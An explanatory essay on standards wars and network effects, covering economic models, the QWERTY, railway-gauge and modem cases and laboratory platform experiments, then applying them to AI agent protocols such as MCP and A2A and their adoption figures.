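# Standards wars and network effects in AI agent protocols, safety standards and US–China rivalry

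## What a standards war is, and what economic models predict

A standards war is a contest for adoption between incompatible technologies that do the same job. It arises in markets where each user gains when others choose the same technology. Past standards wars involved railway gauges, electricity supply, colour television, video cassettes and modems. Economists began to model these contests in the 1980s, and analysts now apply the same ideas to the protocols that connect AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, often through outside tools), such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). They also apply them to rival AI safety standards and to competition between the United States and China over who writes AI standards. How well the ideas apply to AI depends on what the models assume.

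### Terms

A standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or sets requirements for a product or process. A compatibility standard, such as the thread on a bolt or the format of a message between two programs, is useful only if others follow it too, and it becomes more valuable as more of them do. The value of a safety or quality standard need not depend on how many others follow it. A limit on how hot a kettle's handle may get protects the person holding the kettle, however many other kettles meet it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) puts compatibility standards at roughly 43 percent of all American National Standards, with much of the rest concerned with safety and performance measurement. A safety standard can still become more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance if auditors train for one document and foreign regulators accept its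 certificates. The models below assume that value rises with adoption, so an analyst applying them to a safety standard has to show that this holds in that case.

A network effect is the gain to each user when others use the same or a compatible product. The effect is direct when the gain comes from the other users themselves, as with telephones, and indirect when it comes through complements, which are products that make another product more valuable. Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* gives the example of a DVD player, whose owner benefits from other people having players only because studios then release more discs.

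The installed base is the users and equipment already committed to a technology, and a switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to switch to another. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes switching costs, which tie a buyer to her own other purchases, from network effects, which tie her to other people's. Either can produce lock-in, a state in which users stay with a technology because switching alone would lose them more than they gained. Lock-in is seldom absolute, because converters and multi-homing can weaken it. A converter, or gateway, is software or hardware that lets users of one standard fully or partly reach users of another. Multi-homing means supporting two or more rival standards at once, as a shop does when it accepts several payment cards.

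### A market of 100 users

Suppose 100 identical users are all on protocol A, which gives each of them a benefit of 10 + 0.5n, where n is the number of users A has. Each gets 60. Protocol B is better and gives 20 + 0.5n, where n is the number of users B has. If everyone moved to B, each would get 70, but a user who moved alone would get only 20.5.

| Users on B | Each B user gets | Each A user gets |
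|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 59.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 81 | 60.5 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 70 | – |

"Everyone on A" and "everyone on B" are both equilibria, meaning that no single user gains by leaving. A group that moves together ends up better off than it started only if it has more than 80 members, since 20 + 0.5n exceeds 60 only when n exceeds 80. But the market can turn once 40 users are on B, for whatever reason, because the next user then does better to follow them, and so does everyone after her. Economists say a market tips when it moves to one technology once that technology is ahead or expected to win. While B has between 40 and 80 users, people switch because others have switched, and they are temporarily worse off than before anyone moved.

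If a converter preserves a share c of the benefit of reaching A's users, a user who moves to B alone gets 20 + 0.5(1 + 99c). This exceeds the 60 she gets by staying with A once c is above about 0.8, so users can switch without coordinating. If the converter preserves only half the benefit, she gets about 45 by moving and therefore stays with A. Multi-homing, or running both protocols, can also remove the need to coordinate. A user who does this gets B's fixed 20 while still reaching everyone through A, so she gains whenever the second protocol costs her less than 10.

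### Expectations, size and early prices

The arithmetic doesn't determine which of the two equilibria users will reach. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, argued that the answer depends on buyers' expectations. In their model, buyers first form beliefs about the size of each firm's network. Firms then choose how much to sell, taking those beliefs as given, and buyers compare prices. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to her with no network, y is the network size she expects, and v(y) is the value a network of that size adds. Katz and Shapiro consider only outcomes in which the buyers' beliefs prove correct.

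If all products are compatible, they form one network and there is exactly one equilibrium, in which every firm sells the same amount. If they are incompatible, there can be several equilibria. All the firms may be active, or only some of them, and firms with identical costs may end up with unequal market shares only because buyers expected it.

The monopoly case shows how expectations can be self-fulfilling. Let M be the highest r of any buyer, with the other buyers spread evenly below, and let z be total sales. A firm that nobody expects to have users can charge at most M − z, because buyers expect no network to add to its product's value. If the expected winner sells M units or more, that price is zero or below, and the other firm stays out, as buyers expected. This outcome exists when v(M) is at least M, that is, when the network matters a lot relative to the product on its own.

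With network effects, a monopolist may earn less than it would with a competitor. Buyers know that a sole seller will charge high prices, so they expect a small network and will pay less. Promising to sell more would help if buyers believed it, but they have no reason to. Farrell and Simcoe describe a related problem, in which firms that build complements fear that a platform's owner will charge them more later. Some owners have responded by handing control to a standards body, as Xerox researchers did with the Ethernet networking protocol.

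Firms in the 1985 model also choose whether to make their products compatible. Compatibility pools their networks, so a small firm gains access to more users, while a large firm shares the network that set its product apart. Katz and Shapiro therefore find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, even where it would raise total welfare, and that small or weak firms tend to seek it, sometimes even where it would lower total welfare. The outcome depends on how firms can achieve compatibility. A common standard needs the consent of every firm that joins, so the largest can veto it. An adapter needs only one willing firm, so the small firm can build one over the large firm's objections unless patents or copyright prevent it. If firms can pay each other, a common standard may still be possible, because the small firm and its allies can compensate the large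 one.

Varian lists dominant firms that behaved as the model predicts: the Bell System refused competing carriers access to its long-distance service in the 1890s, and Marconi's marine radio company would not interconnect with other systems. But he also uses an equation from his work with Carl Shapiro to show when a dominant firm should agree to a common standard. In the equation, a firm's value is its market share times the total value of the industry. A firm with 80 percent of a market worth 100 is worth 80. If a common standard triples the market but cuts the firm's share to 30 percent, the firm is worth 90. *Standards wars* (Varian 1998), a set of lecture slides, cites an estimate that the settlement between rival makers of 56K modems would triple the market.

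An owner can also use price to influence buyers' expectations. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) compares technologies that have a sponsor with technologies that nobody owns. A sponsor is an owner willing to lose money on early sales in the hope of profit later. In the paper's set-up, two groups of buyers choose in turn between two incompatible technologies. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) used the same set-up in a laboratory experiment.

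The 100-user market shows how B's owner can profit by taking early losses. Suppose users move one at a time and consider only how many users each side has now. B's owner must pay the first user to move at least 39.5 to make up for her loss, the second 38.5, and so on down to 0.5 for the fortieth, or 800 in all. After that, users would pay to join B, from 0.5 for the forty-first to 59.5 for the last, or 1,800 in all. Economists call the early discount penetration pricing.

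Which technology wins therefore depends on whether the competing technologies have owners, or "sponsors". Katz and Shapiro find that when neither of two technologies has a sponsor, the one that is better today tends to dominate. If only one has a sponsor, the sponsored one has the advantage and may win even if it is worse. If both do, the one that will be better in the future has the advantage, because its owner expects more later profit and can spend more to attract early buyers. In principle, this competition for early buyers can pass the winner's later profits on to users in advance. Farrell and Klemperer think it often fails to, and that the users who get the early bargains are not the ones who pay later.

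### Chance

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models competition between technologies that have no owners. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), had set out the same model. It has two types of adopter in equal numbers, who arrive one at a time in random order. R types initially prefer technology A, and S types prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful every time someone adopts it. An arriving adopter chooses whichever technology is worth more to her at that moment and keeps it.

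At first R types take A and S types take B, so A's lead rises or falls by one at each step, as if on the toss of a coin. Suppose each type prefers its favourite by 10 and every earlier adopter adds 0.5. Once A leads by more than 20, S types prefer A as well, so everyone who arrives afterwards takes A and its lead keeps growing. The same happens for B if it leads by more than 20. With these numbers each technology wins half the time. If R types preferred A by 15 instead, B would need a lead of more than 30 to win them over, and A would take the market about 60 percent of the time. B would take it the other 40 percent of the time, with the same technologies and tastes, because the adopters arrived in a different order.

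This is path dependence, the dependence of an outcome on the order of earlier events. An observer who knew everything about supply and demand could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. A small tax or subsidy could not reverse the result afterwards. The winner may also be the worse technology in the long run. Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example, but it is disputed. These results depend on a technology improving as more people adopt it. If adoption instead makes it more expensive, as when the good dam sites for hydroelectric power run out, the same random arrivals of adopters lead to an even split every time. Arthur notes that two technologies can also share the market if the gains from adoption level off.

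Adopters in Arthur's model do not look ahead, and foresight would not necessarily help them. It would help in the 100-user market, where all users want the same thing. If they chose in a known order, and each could work out what all the later ones would do, the first would move to B, confident that the other 99 would follow. Farrell and Klemperer accept this logic for anyone who "trusts long chains of backward induction". But when adopters' tastes differ, as in Arthur's model, expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

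### Too slow or too fast, by committee or by market

Most real changes of standard happen gradually. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that gradual switching can bias the result in either direction. Early movers suffer most from being temporarily incompatible with everyone else, so they may refuse to start a change that would benefit all users. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. The first user to leave A for B, with her 20.5, is in that position.

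The opposite error, excess momentum, occurs when users switch without considering the loss to those left behind. Suppose B's fixed value in the example is instead 35, and 40 of the 100 users cannot leave A. If the other 60 move to B, each gets 65 instead of 60, while the 40 who remain drop from 60 to 30. The 60 still move, even though they gain only 300 in total and the other 40 lose 1,200. In such markets, a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently, and announcing a product before it exists can determine whether users wait for it. Farrell and Saloner do not conclude that either tactic is always harmful.

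*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for parties to choose a standard when they all want a common one but disagree about which. In a committee, they negotiate before anyone commits, and each holds out in the hope that another gives way. In a market, one party commits irrevocably without negotiating and the others follow, unless two commit to different standards at once. In the paper's model, the committee is slower but reaches agreement more often, and it gives better results even after accounting for the value of speed. A hybrid, in which parties negotiate but may also commit on their own, does better still.

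Farrell and Simcoe widen the comparison to four paths to compatibility, and firms may start on one and veer onto another.

- **A standards war.** It can be quick, but it strands whoever backed the loser, and cautious buyers may hold off until it is over.
- **Negotiation in a standards body.** The process gives weight to technical quality, and anyone with the power to block can delay it. Sponsors can also shop for the friendliest body whose approval still persuades users, a finding Farrell and Simcoe take from work by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole. It bears on safety certificates at least as much as on plugs.
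- **Following a leader**, such as a dominant firm, a large customer or a government. This avoids deadlock, at the risk that the leader chooses badly or in its own interest. Governments may lack the expertise, and can lock a market in to the standard they picked.
- **Converters and multi-homing.** Nobody has to agree on a single standard or bear the whole cost of switching. But a firm may build a converter into a rival's network while trying to keep its own closed.

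### Shapiro and Varian's framework

Shapiro and Varian (1999), in *The Art of Standards Wars*, turned this theory and dozens of past contests into advice for managers. Their book *Information Rules* covers the same ground. They sort wars by whether each new technology is an evolution, which works with the products its users already have, or a revolution, which doesn't. Rival evolutions are each compatible with the older technology but not with each other, and course slides from National Chiao Tung University (2006) give 56K modems and the versions of Unix as examples. In a contest of rival revolutions, such as Nintendo 64 against Sony PlayStation, neither technology is compatible with the older one. The mixed case sets evolution against revolution, as when the spreadsheet Excel challenged Lotus 1-2-3. The distinction matters because users who switch to a revolution give up their existing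 network. In the 100-user market, a lone user without a converter would gain by switching to B only if B's fixed value were above 59.5, nearly six times A's.

Seven assets decide how well a firm can fight:

- an installed base that the firm controls
- patents, copyrights and other intellectual property
- a capacity to keep innovating
- a head start on rivals
- skill in manufacturing
- a strong position in complements
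- a brand and reputation that buyers trust

Some of these follow directly from the models. Network effects come from an installed base and complements, and reputation works by shaping expectations. Katz and Shapiro suggested in 1985 that a reputation for market leadership may explain IBM's rapid rise in personal computers. Manufacturing skill plays no part in their model, which assumes that every firm has the same production costs.

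Varian names two basic tactics. The first is pre-emption, which means building an installed base early. It can backfire when the technology is improving fast, because a later entrant may have something much better. The second is managing expectations, which means persuading users that your side will win. During the modem war, each side advertised that it had 80 percent of the market. The summary of *The Art of Standards Wars* adds building alliances. For a firm that has fallen behind, Varian's slides suggest adapters, very low prices (which he thinks are hard to make work) and going to court.

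The chapter *Waging a Standards War* in *Information Rules* describes three ways a standards war can end. Modem makers reached a truce, video games settled into a duopoly, and other wars end with a single winner. Farrell and Simcoe observe that many of the well-known wars of this last kind concern media formats. The framework helps describe a contest and gives a firm a list of things to check. But it doesn't weight the seven assets, so two analysts could apply it to the same contest and predict different winners.

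### What the models leave open

Katz and Shapiro acknowledged that their 1985 model covers a single period and requires expectations to be correct without explaining how they form, and they declined to draw policy conclusions from it. The missing explanation matters because expectations determine which equilibrium occurs when several are possible. Arthur attributes the outcome to events that are by definition outside the observer's knowledge, and he gets a clean result by ruling out ownership, pricing and waiting. Varian presents the usual diagram of critical mass but calls its dynamics "rather ad hoc" and says that economic theory is weak on how such markets change over time.

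The predictions are also sensitive to numbers that are hard to observe. If the network benefit in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per user, each user gets 20 when everyone is on A, but a user who switches to B alone gets 20.1, so the trap disappears. Suppose instead that the benefit stays at 0.5 but stops growing at 30 users, which could be realistic for a business that deals with a few dozen partners. Each user then gets 25 when everyone is on A, and only 11 users need to move together to gain, compared with 81 in the original example.

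Some economists doubt that the problem is as common as the models imply. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that much of what the literature calls a network externality is not a market failure, because owners and contracts can deal with it. For example, an owner of B could pay the first 40 users to move. This argument is weaker when nobody owns the better technology, or when the owner cannot tell which users would bring others along.

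Incompatible standards can persist side by side, even though theory suggests that markets may tip. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) points to many prominent cases. Sometimes users want variety more than a common network, and sometimes the supposed rivals turn out to do different jobs. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Bluetooth, which its designers conceived as a standard for home networking. It lost that market to Wi-Fi and then spread in headsets, keyboards and remote controls.

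## What historical cases and laboratory experiments found

Katz and Shapiro's model and Arthur's both allow a market to settle on the worse of two technologies, but neither can show how often this happens. Most of the debate about whether it happens in real markets has been about the QWERTY keyboard.

### David's account of QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's type struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see it, and the typebars tended to jam when she hit keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and made the last changes, which put every letter of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that salesmen could type it quickly.

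QWERTY's early lead was small. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rival typewriters were arriving that had no typebars to jam. Some of these rivals used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

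David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and, he says, developed on the Remington layout from the outset. Three conditions then held. The first, which he calls technical interrelatedness, is that a typewriter is worth more to an office if typists know its layout, and knowing a layout is worth more if offices own the machines. The second is economies of scale. Each additional QWERTY typist or machine made the whole system cheaper to use, so the next learner was more likely to choose it. The third is near-irreversible investment. Manufacturers could cheaply change a layout but typists could not cheaply unlearn one, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

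Chance plays the same role in David's account as in Arthur's model, which David cites. David illustrates it with an urn of coloured balls, in which each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. If the advantage of being ahead grows strongly enough, nearly all the balls end up the same colour.

To argue that QWERTY was also an inferior keyboard, David relied on the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, and on wartime experiments by the US Navy. He wrote that the experiments had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within their first ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system", but said that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

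### The typing tests

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Their shorter account in *Reason*, *Typing Errors* (1996), gives figures for the main tests. It also describes how they searched several national libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy with a Dvorak advocacy group in a Vermont farmhouse.

| Test | Typists | Training | Result |
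|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, Dvorak group | 14 | 83 hours | From 32 to 56 words a minute |
| Navy, QWERTY group | 18 | – | 28 percent faster, from 29 words a minute |
| Strong (1956), Dvorak group | 10 | Over 100 hours | Back to their old QWERTY speed |
| Western Electric (1973), Dvorak | 6 | 104 hours | 2.6 percent faster than on QWERTY |
| Oregon State (1978), Dvorak | – | 100 hours | Up to 97.6 percent of their old speed |

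The Navy's Dvorak typists improved by 75 percent and its QWERTY typists by 28 percent, but the two figures are not comparable. The Navy compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, but used averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the starting scores was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The Navy didn't explain in its report how it chose either group. Dvorak held the patent on the keyboard and was then the Navy's expert on time-and-motion studies. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the experiment himself.

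Strong ran the later test for the General Services Administration, the agency that buys the US government's equipment. Ten government typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day until they regained their old speed. They then kept training, while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill took extra training on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. The government had announced the experiment in January 1956 and, according to the Library of Congress (2023), decided a few months later to stay with QWERTY.

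Strong's design is better, but he had only ten typists in each group, and the dispute has continued. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of distorting the record themselves, partly by leaving out facts about Strong. Strong also tested only whether an office should retrain people who already type, which is a narrower question than the one David raised. The evidence on whether beginners should learn Dvorak is poor. Dvorak's own studies compared pupils at a university laboratory school with pupils at ordinary high schools, and the two groups took different tests. In analyses of hand and finger movement, the layouts differ by a few percentage points.

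The ten-day figure is hard to believe for another reason. Liebowitz and Margolis work out that it implies a return of about 2,200 percent a year, and they ask why employers with large typing pools would turn that down. David had an answer ready: a firm has little reason to pay for a skill that its typists can take to another employer. But if ten days of work repaid the cost, the firm would profit from any typist who stayed for a month. Either the Navy's figure is wrong or David's explanation of why employers ignored it is too weak. The other tests suggest that the figure is wrong. (Liebowitz and Margolis sometimes give the claim as ten days from the start of training. That can't be right either, since 83 hours at two hours a day takes about eight weeks.)

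Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the history. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and QWERTY did not win them all. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. Six months earlier, Remington's champion Frank McGurrin had won a five-minute contest in New York with 95.8, barely ahead of May Orr's 95.2. Liebowitz and Margolis take the contests as proof that QWERTY faced real competition and that nobody surpassed it. The contests do show competition, but if the rival layouts were about equally fast, merit doesn't explain why QWERTY won, and David's account of an early lead among typists still could. Galbraith and Kay (2025) also reject David's account in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, arguing that the layout was part of an efficient design strategy, which the firm's intellectual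 property helped to conceal.

Computers later removed most of the coordination problem. Anyone can now switch a keyboard to Dvorak in software, without waiting for an employer to buy a machine or for other typists to switch, but few people have. The remaining obstacle is the effort of relearning to type, which is a switching cost, not a network effect. QWERTY's dominance today is therefore weak evidence for a trap like the one in the 100-user market, where people stay only because others do.

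### Which errors could anyone have avoided?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis respond to the wider theory by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence. They illustrate each with a hypothetical version of the contest between the Beta and VHS video formats.

- **First degree.** The formats are equally good, and chance decides which one wins. The choice lasts, but nobody loses by it.
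- **Second degree.** VHS wins, and Beta later proves better in ways that nobody could have known when people were buying. Buyers may regret the result, but they made no error given what they knew.
- **Third degree.** People could have known at the time that Beta was better, a feasible way of getting it existed, and the market still chose VHS. It also counts if switching today would be worth the cost and people still fail to switch.

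Only the third degree implies an avoidable error. David's claim about the Navy tests puts QWERTY in the third degree, since anyone could benefit by switching to a keyboard whose gains cover the cost of retraining in ten days. Without that claim, his history supports the first degree, or perhaps the second.

The distinction is useful, but it depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of organising a move in the cost of switching. In the 100-user market, moving everyone to the better protocol is worth 10 to each user, or 1,000 in total. If organising the move would cost 1,200, staying put is not an error by this test, even though every user would prefer the other outcome. That is reasonable advice for a government that can't organise the move at lower cost. It also makes third-degree cases very hard to find, because a critic can always attribute a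 failure to switch to the cost of organising. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, rejects a later defence of David by Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl on similar grounds, saying that it overlooks whether anyone could have remedied the outcome beforehand. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics assume.

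### Railway gauges and modems

Two other cases have better data than the keyboard, and neither ended in lasting lock-in.

A railway gains from sharing its neighbours' gauge because trains can then run on both lines. *Path Dependence*, an entry in the Economic History Association's encyclopedia, notes that new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred another. Established lines were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did too. Railways in the US South faced this problem until 1886. Most of their track was some three inches wider than the standard gauge used elsewhere in the country, and that year they converted about 13,000 miles of it in two days.

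Daniel Gross (2020), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, used freight records for individual routes to measure the effect of the conversion. Traffic shifted heavily from steamships to railways, but total shipments and prices on those routes did not change. Gross's explanation is that the carriers belonged to a cartel, which made the conversion easier to organise but also kept prices where they were, so shippers got none of the saving. The railways avoided excess inertia, the reluctance to move first that Farrell and Saloner described, because they already had a cartel to coordinate them. The case can't show whether competing railways would have managed the same conversion, or how prices would have changed if they had.

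The contest over 56K modems is closer to the models, because two incompatible designs reached the market at almost the same time. US Robotics sold one, called X2, and Rockwell and Lucent backed the other, K56Flex. Home users got full speed only if their internet provider used the same design. Many in the industry expected providers to settle on one.

In *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (2006), Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman found that an internet provider was less likely to adopt a modem design the more of its competitors had adopted it. A plausible reason is that a provider that matched its neighbours had to compete with them for the same modem owners, while one that chose the other design faced little competition for some customers. Providers remained split between the two designs until the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations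 agency, produced a common standard in 1998.

The modem case fits poorly with a model in which adopters simply gain from each other's choices. Providers and their customers benefited from using the same standard, but providers that shared a standard also competed for the same customers. An analyst who considered only the network effect would have predicted that the market would tip to one standard.

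### Platforms in the laboratory

Researchers can't rerun the keyboard market of the 1890s with a different layout in the lead. Economists also tend to study contests that are already famous, often because the result looked like a mistake, so these cases can't show how often markets choose the worse standard. Laboratory markets avoid both problems because the experimenter decides which platform is better and can repeat the contest.

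Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2009. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) describes the design and reports a replication in Norway that used the original software. Each market has four people, divided equally into two types comparable to buyers and sellers. In every round, each person picks one of two platforms without talking to the others. Participants earn more when people of the opposite type choose the same platform, and usually less when the other person of their own type does, as with the modem providers.

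In one version, each player gets 9 points a round after access fees if all four are on the better platform, and 7 if all four are on the worse one. A player who moves alone to the better platform gets 1. The experimenters give the worse platform a head start by opening only that one for the first five rounds. The players then choose freely for the next ten.

The head start made no lasting difference. Hossain and Morgan report that their subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs, according to their summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, announced that the market "always goes to the superior platform". "Always" is too strong, because even if the sixty runs were fully independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent.

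Leaving the worse platform also carries little risk in this experiment. If one player of each type moves to the better platform, both get 7 points, the same as before. Two people can therefore start the change without losing points, whereas in the 100-user market a group needs 81 members before they gain by moving together. A player who moves too early loses 6 points for one round and can then go back, while David's typists had months of training at stake. The experiment therefore tests whether people can coordinate their expectations, but leaves out the near-irreversible investment on which David's account depends. However, the ban on talking makes coordination harder than in a real market, where firms can announce plans and form alliances.

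Heggedal and Helland first replicated Hossain and Morgan's result, then raised a single payoff. A player who was on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type, but without the rival of her own type, now got 19 points instead of 8. Even with 8 points, she would have chosen that platform in that situation, because the alternative gave her 1. The new payoff resembles the profit of a firm that has a platform's customers to itself.

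Coordination broke down. The figures below are the average shares of choices that went to the better platform in the last ten rounds, after the players had been through two earlier contests.

| Platform that came first | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| The worse one | 93 percent | 24 percent |
| The better one | 99 percent | 51 percent |

A head start for the worse platform now mattered, and the differences between the rows are statistically significant under both sets of payoffs. The platforms that came first also differed in their access fees, but Heggedal and Helland found no sign that fees affected the outcome. Each cell has only four or five markets, and the players were students who earned about 196 kroner for 75 minutes.

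Heggedal and Helland say that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes, because behaviour didn't stabilise on the worse platform. With the raised payoff, 27 percent of players changed platform from one round to the next, against 4 percent with the original payoffs. That describes the average market, but some individual markets look a good deal like QWERTY. In one, only 5 percent of choices went to the better platform. With four players and ten rounds, that is two choices out of 40, so all four players must have been together on the worse platform in at least eight rounds. In two more of the 15 markets with a raised payoff, all four must have been together there in at least six rounds.

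An earlier experiment by Hossain, Dylan Minor and Morgan had also produced failures, with the better platform's share at 50 to 60 percent. In that experiment, the worse platform was the safer choice for a player unsure of what the others would do, so standard theory could explain the failures. Heggedal and Helland found failure even where the better platform was also the safer one. Their players seemed to follow a simple learning pattern, returning to choices that had scored well before. A model that only lists equilibria can't capture this. Nobody earns the 19 points in any equilibrium where players keep to one platform, so in theory the change should not have affected which equilibrium they reached.

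## What adoption records show about AI agent protocols

MCP and A2A, the two best-known agent protocols, mostly do different jobs, so they compete little with each other, and most of the rivalry over standards is elsewhere.

### A tool call and a delegation

MCP connects an agent to a tool, such as a calendar or a database. The tool's provider runs a small program called an MCP server, which handles requests to the tool. The application that contains the AI model acts as the client. It gets a list of tools from the server, with each tool's name, description and required inputs, and passes the list to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the request to the server. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the request names a tool called "search_docs" and gives it the query "MCP spec". The server runs the search and returns the result to the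 client, which passes it to the model.

A shared protocol helps by reducing the number of connectors needed. Ten applications and 1,000 tools could need 10,000 separate connectors. If they all use one protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

A2A connects one agent to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists what it can do and how to reach it. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, one agent requests a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport from another. The second agent opens a task, and the first can wait for the answer, check on the task or receive updates. The second agent does not reveal its model, plans or tools to the first.

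The route-finding agent may well use MCP to call a map service while it works. More A2A delegations can therefore mean more MCP calls, which makes the two protocols complements. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes them as layers of one stack. They overlap somewhat, since a developer can wrap an agent as an MCP tool and let other agents call it. *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, notes that MCP's promoters have also presented it as a way to connect agents to each other.

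### Where protocols do compete

IBM Research's Agent Communication Protocol was a direct rival to A2A. It gave agents a fixed set of message types, such as "propose", "accept", "reject" and "counter", according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026). The rivalry ended when IBM's protocol was merged into A2A. *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026), a Korean introduction to A2A, lists IBM Research on A2A's steering committee with Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and four other companies.

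In Katz and Shapiro's model, the weaker side seeks compatibility and the stronger side resists it. Here IBM, the weaker side, did seek compatibility, but Google did not resist. A likely reason is that Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and so had little to gain from keeping IBM out.

Discovery, meaning how an agent finds the services it needs, is still contested. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several candidates. Authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched Agentic Resource Discovery in the summer of 2026. The other options are AGNTCY, which came from Cisco, and the Agent Network Protocol. Branscombe points out that whoever controls discovery can influence which services agents find. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told her that organisations were engaged in a "land grab". Some organisations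 are backing more than one protocol. Cisco, for example, started AGNTCY and also contributed to Agentic Resource Discovery.

Payment protocols also compete. Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol in 2025, and OpenAI and Stripe have the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The market need not settle on one payment protocol, because a merchant can support two. *跨系統AI時代來臨 科技巨頭力推A2UI與PAP開放標準* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a related proposal from Meta and the start-up Sierra. Their Personal Agent Protocol, first released in draft in October 2026, would let a website check whom an agent works for and what it may do.

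### From Anthropic to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP as open source on 25 November 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by two of the protocol's lead maintainers, reports that monthly downloads of its software kits passed 90 million in November 2025 and 700 million a year later. Among Anthropic's competitors, Google and Microsoft include MCP clients in their coding tools, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, and OpenAI has been adding full MCP support to ChatGPT. Competitors' staff also help develop the protocol. For example, a Google employee co-wrote *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026), which describes a planned extension for moving files.

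In December 2025, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol moved to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) announced on 27 August that the protocol had also joined AAIF. By 22 October, AAIF had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The latest to join included China's Ant Group, as a Gold Member, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as an Associate Member.

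This sequence resembles the hybrid that Farrell and Saloner favoured, in which a party may commit on its own while others negotiate. Anthropic committed first, and a committee took over about a year later. The handover may have reassured firms that feared depending on a competitor, as Xerox's handover of Ethernet did. But it can't explain MCP's growth in its first year, because monthly downloads had already reached 90 million before it happened. Later growth coincided with a general rise in the use of agents, so the download figures don't show how much the handover contributed.

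### What the figures count

Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system that reinstalls a package every night adds about 30 downloads a month, even if nobody uses it. Downloads also miss some use, because a person who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot downloads nothing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) treats downloads as a proxy for interest and could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download data.

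Counts of servers vary even more. The commercial tracker AgentMarketIndex takes the list for its *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* from MCP's official registry. The security study *Exposed by Design* (2026) instead searched the internet for servers and checked which ones responded.

| Number | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78,140 | Listings | December 2026 | AgentMarketIndex |
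| 24,806 | Listings with a readable download count | December 2026 | AgentMarketIndex |
| Over 21,000 | Estimated MCP-related internet addresses | May 2026 | Censys estimate, in *Exposed by Design* |
| About 640 | Servers confirmed as active | July 2026 | *Exposed by Design* |

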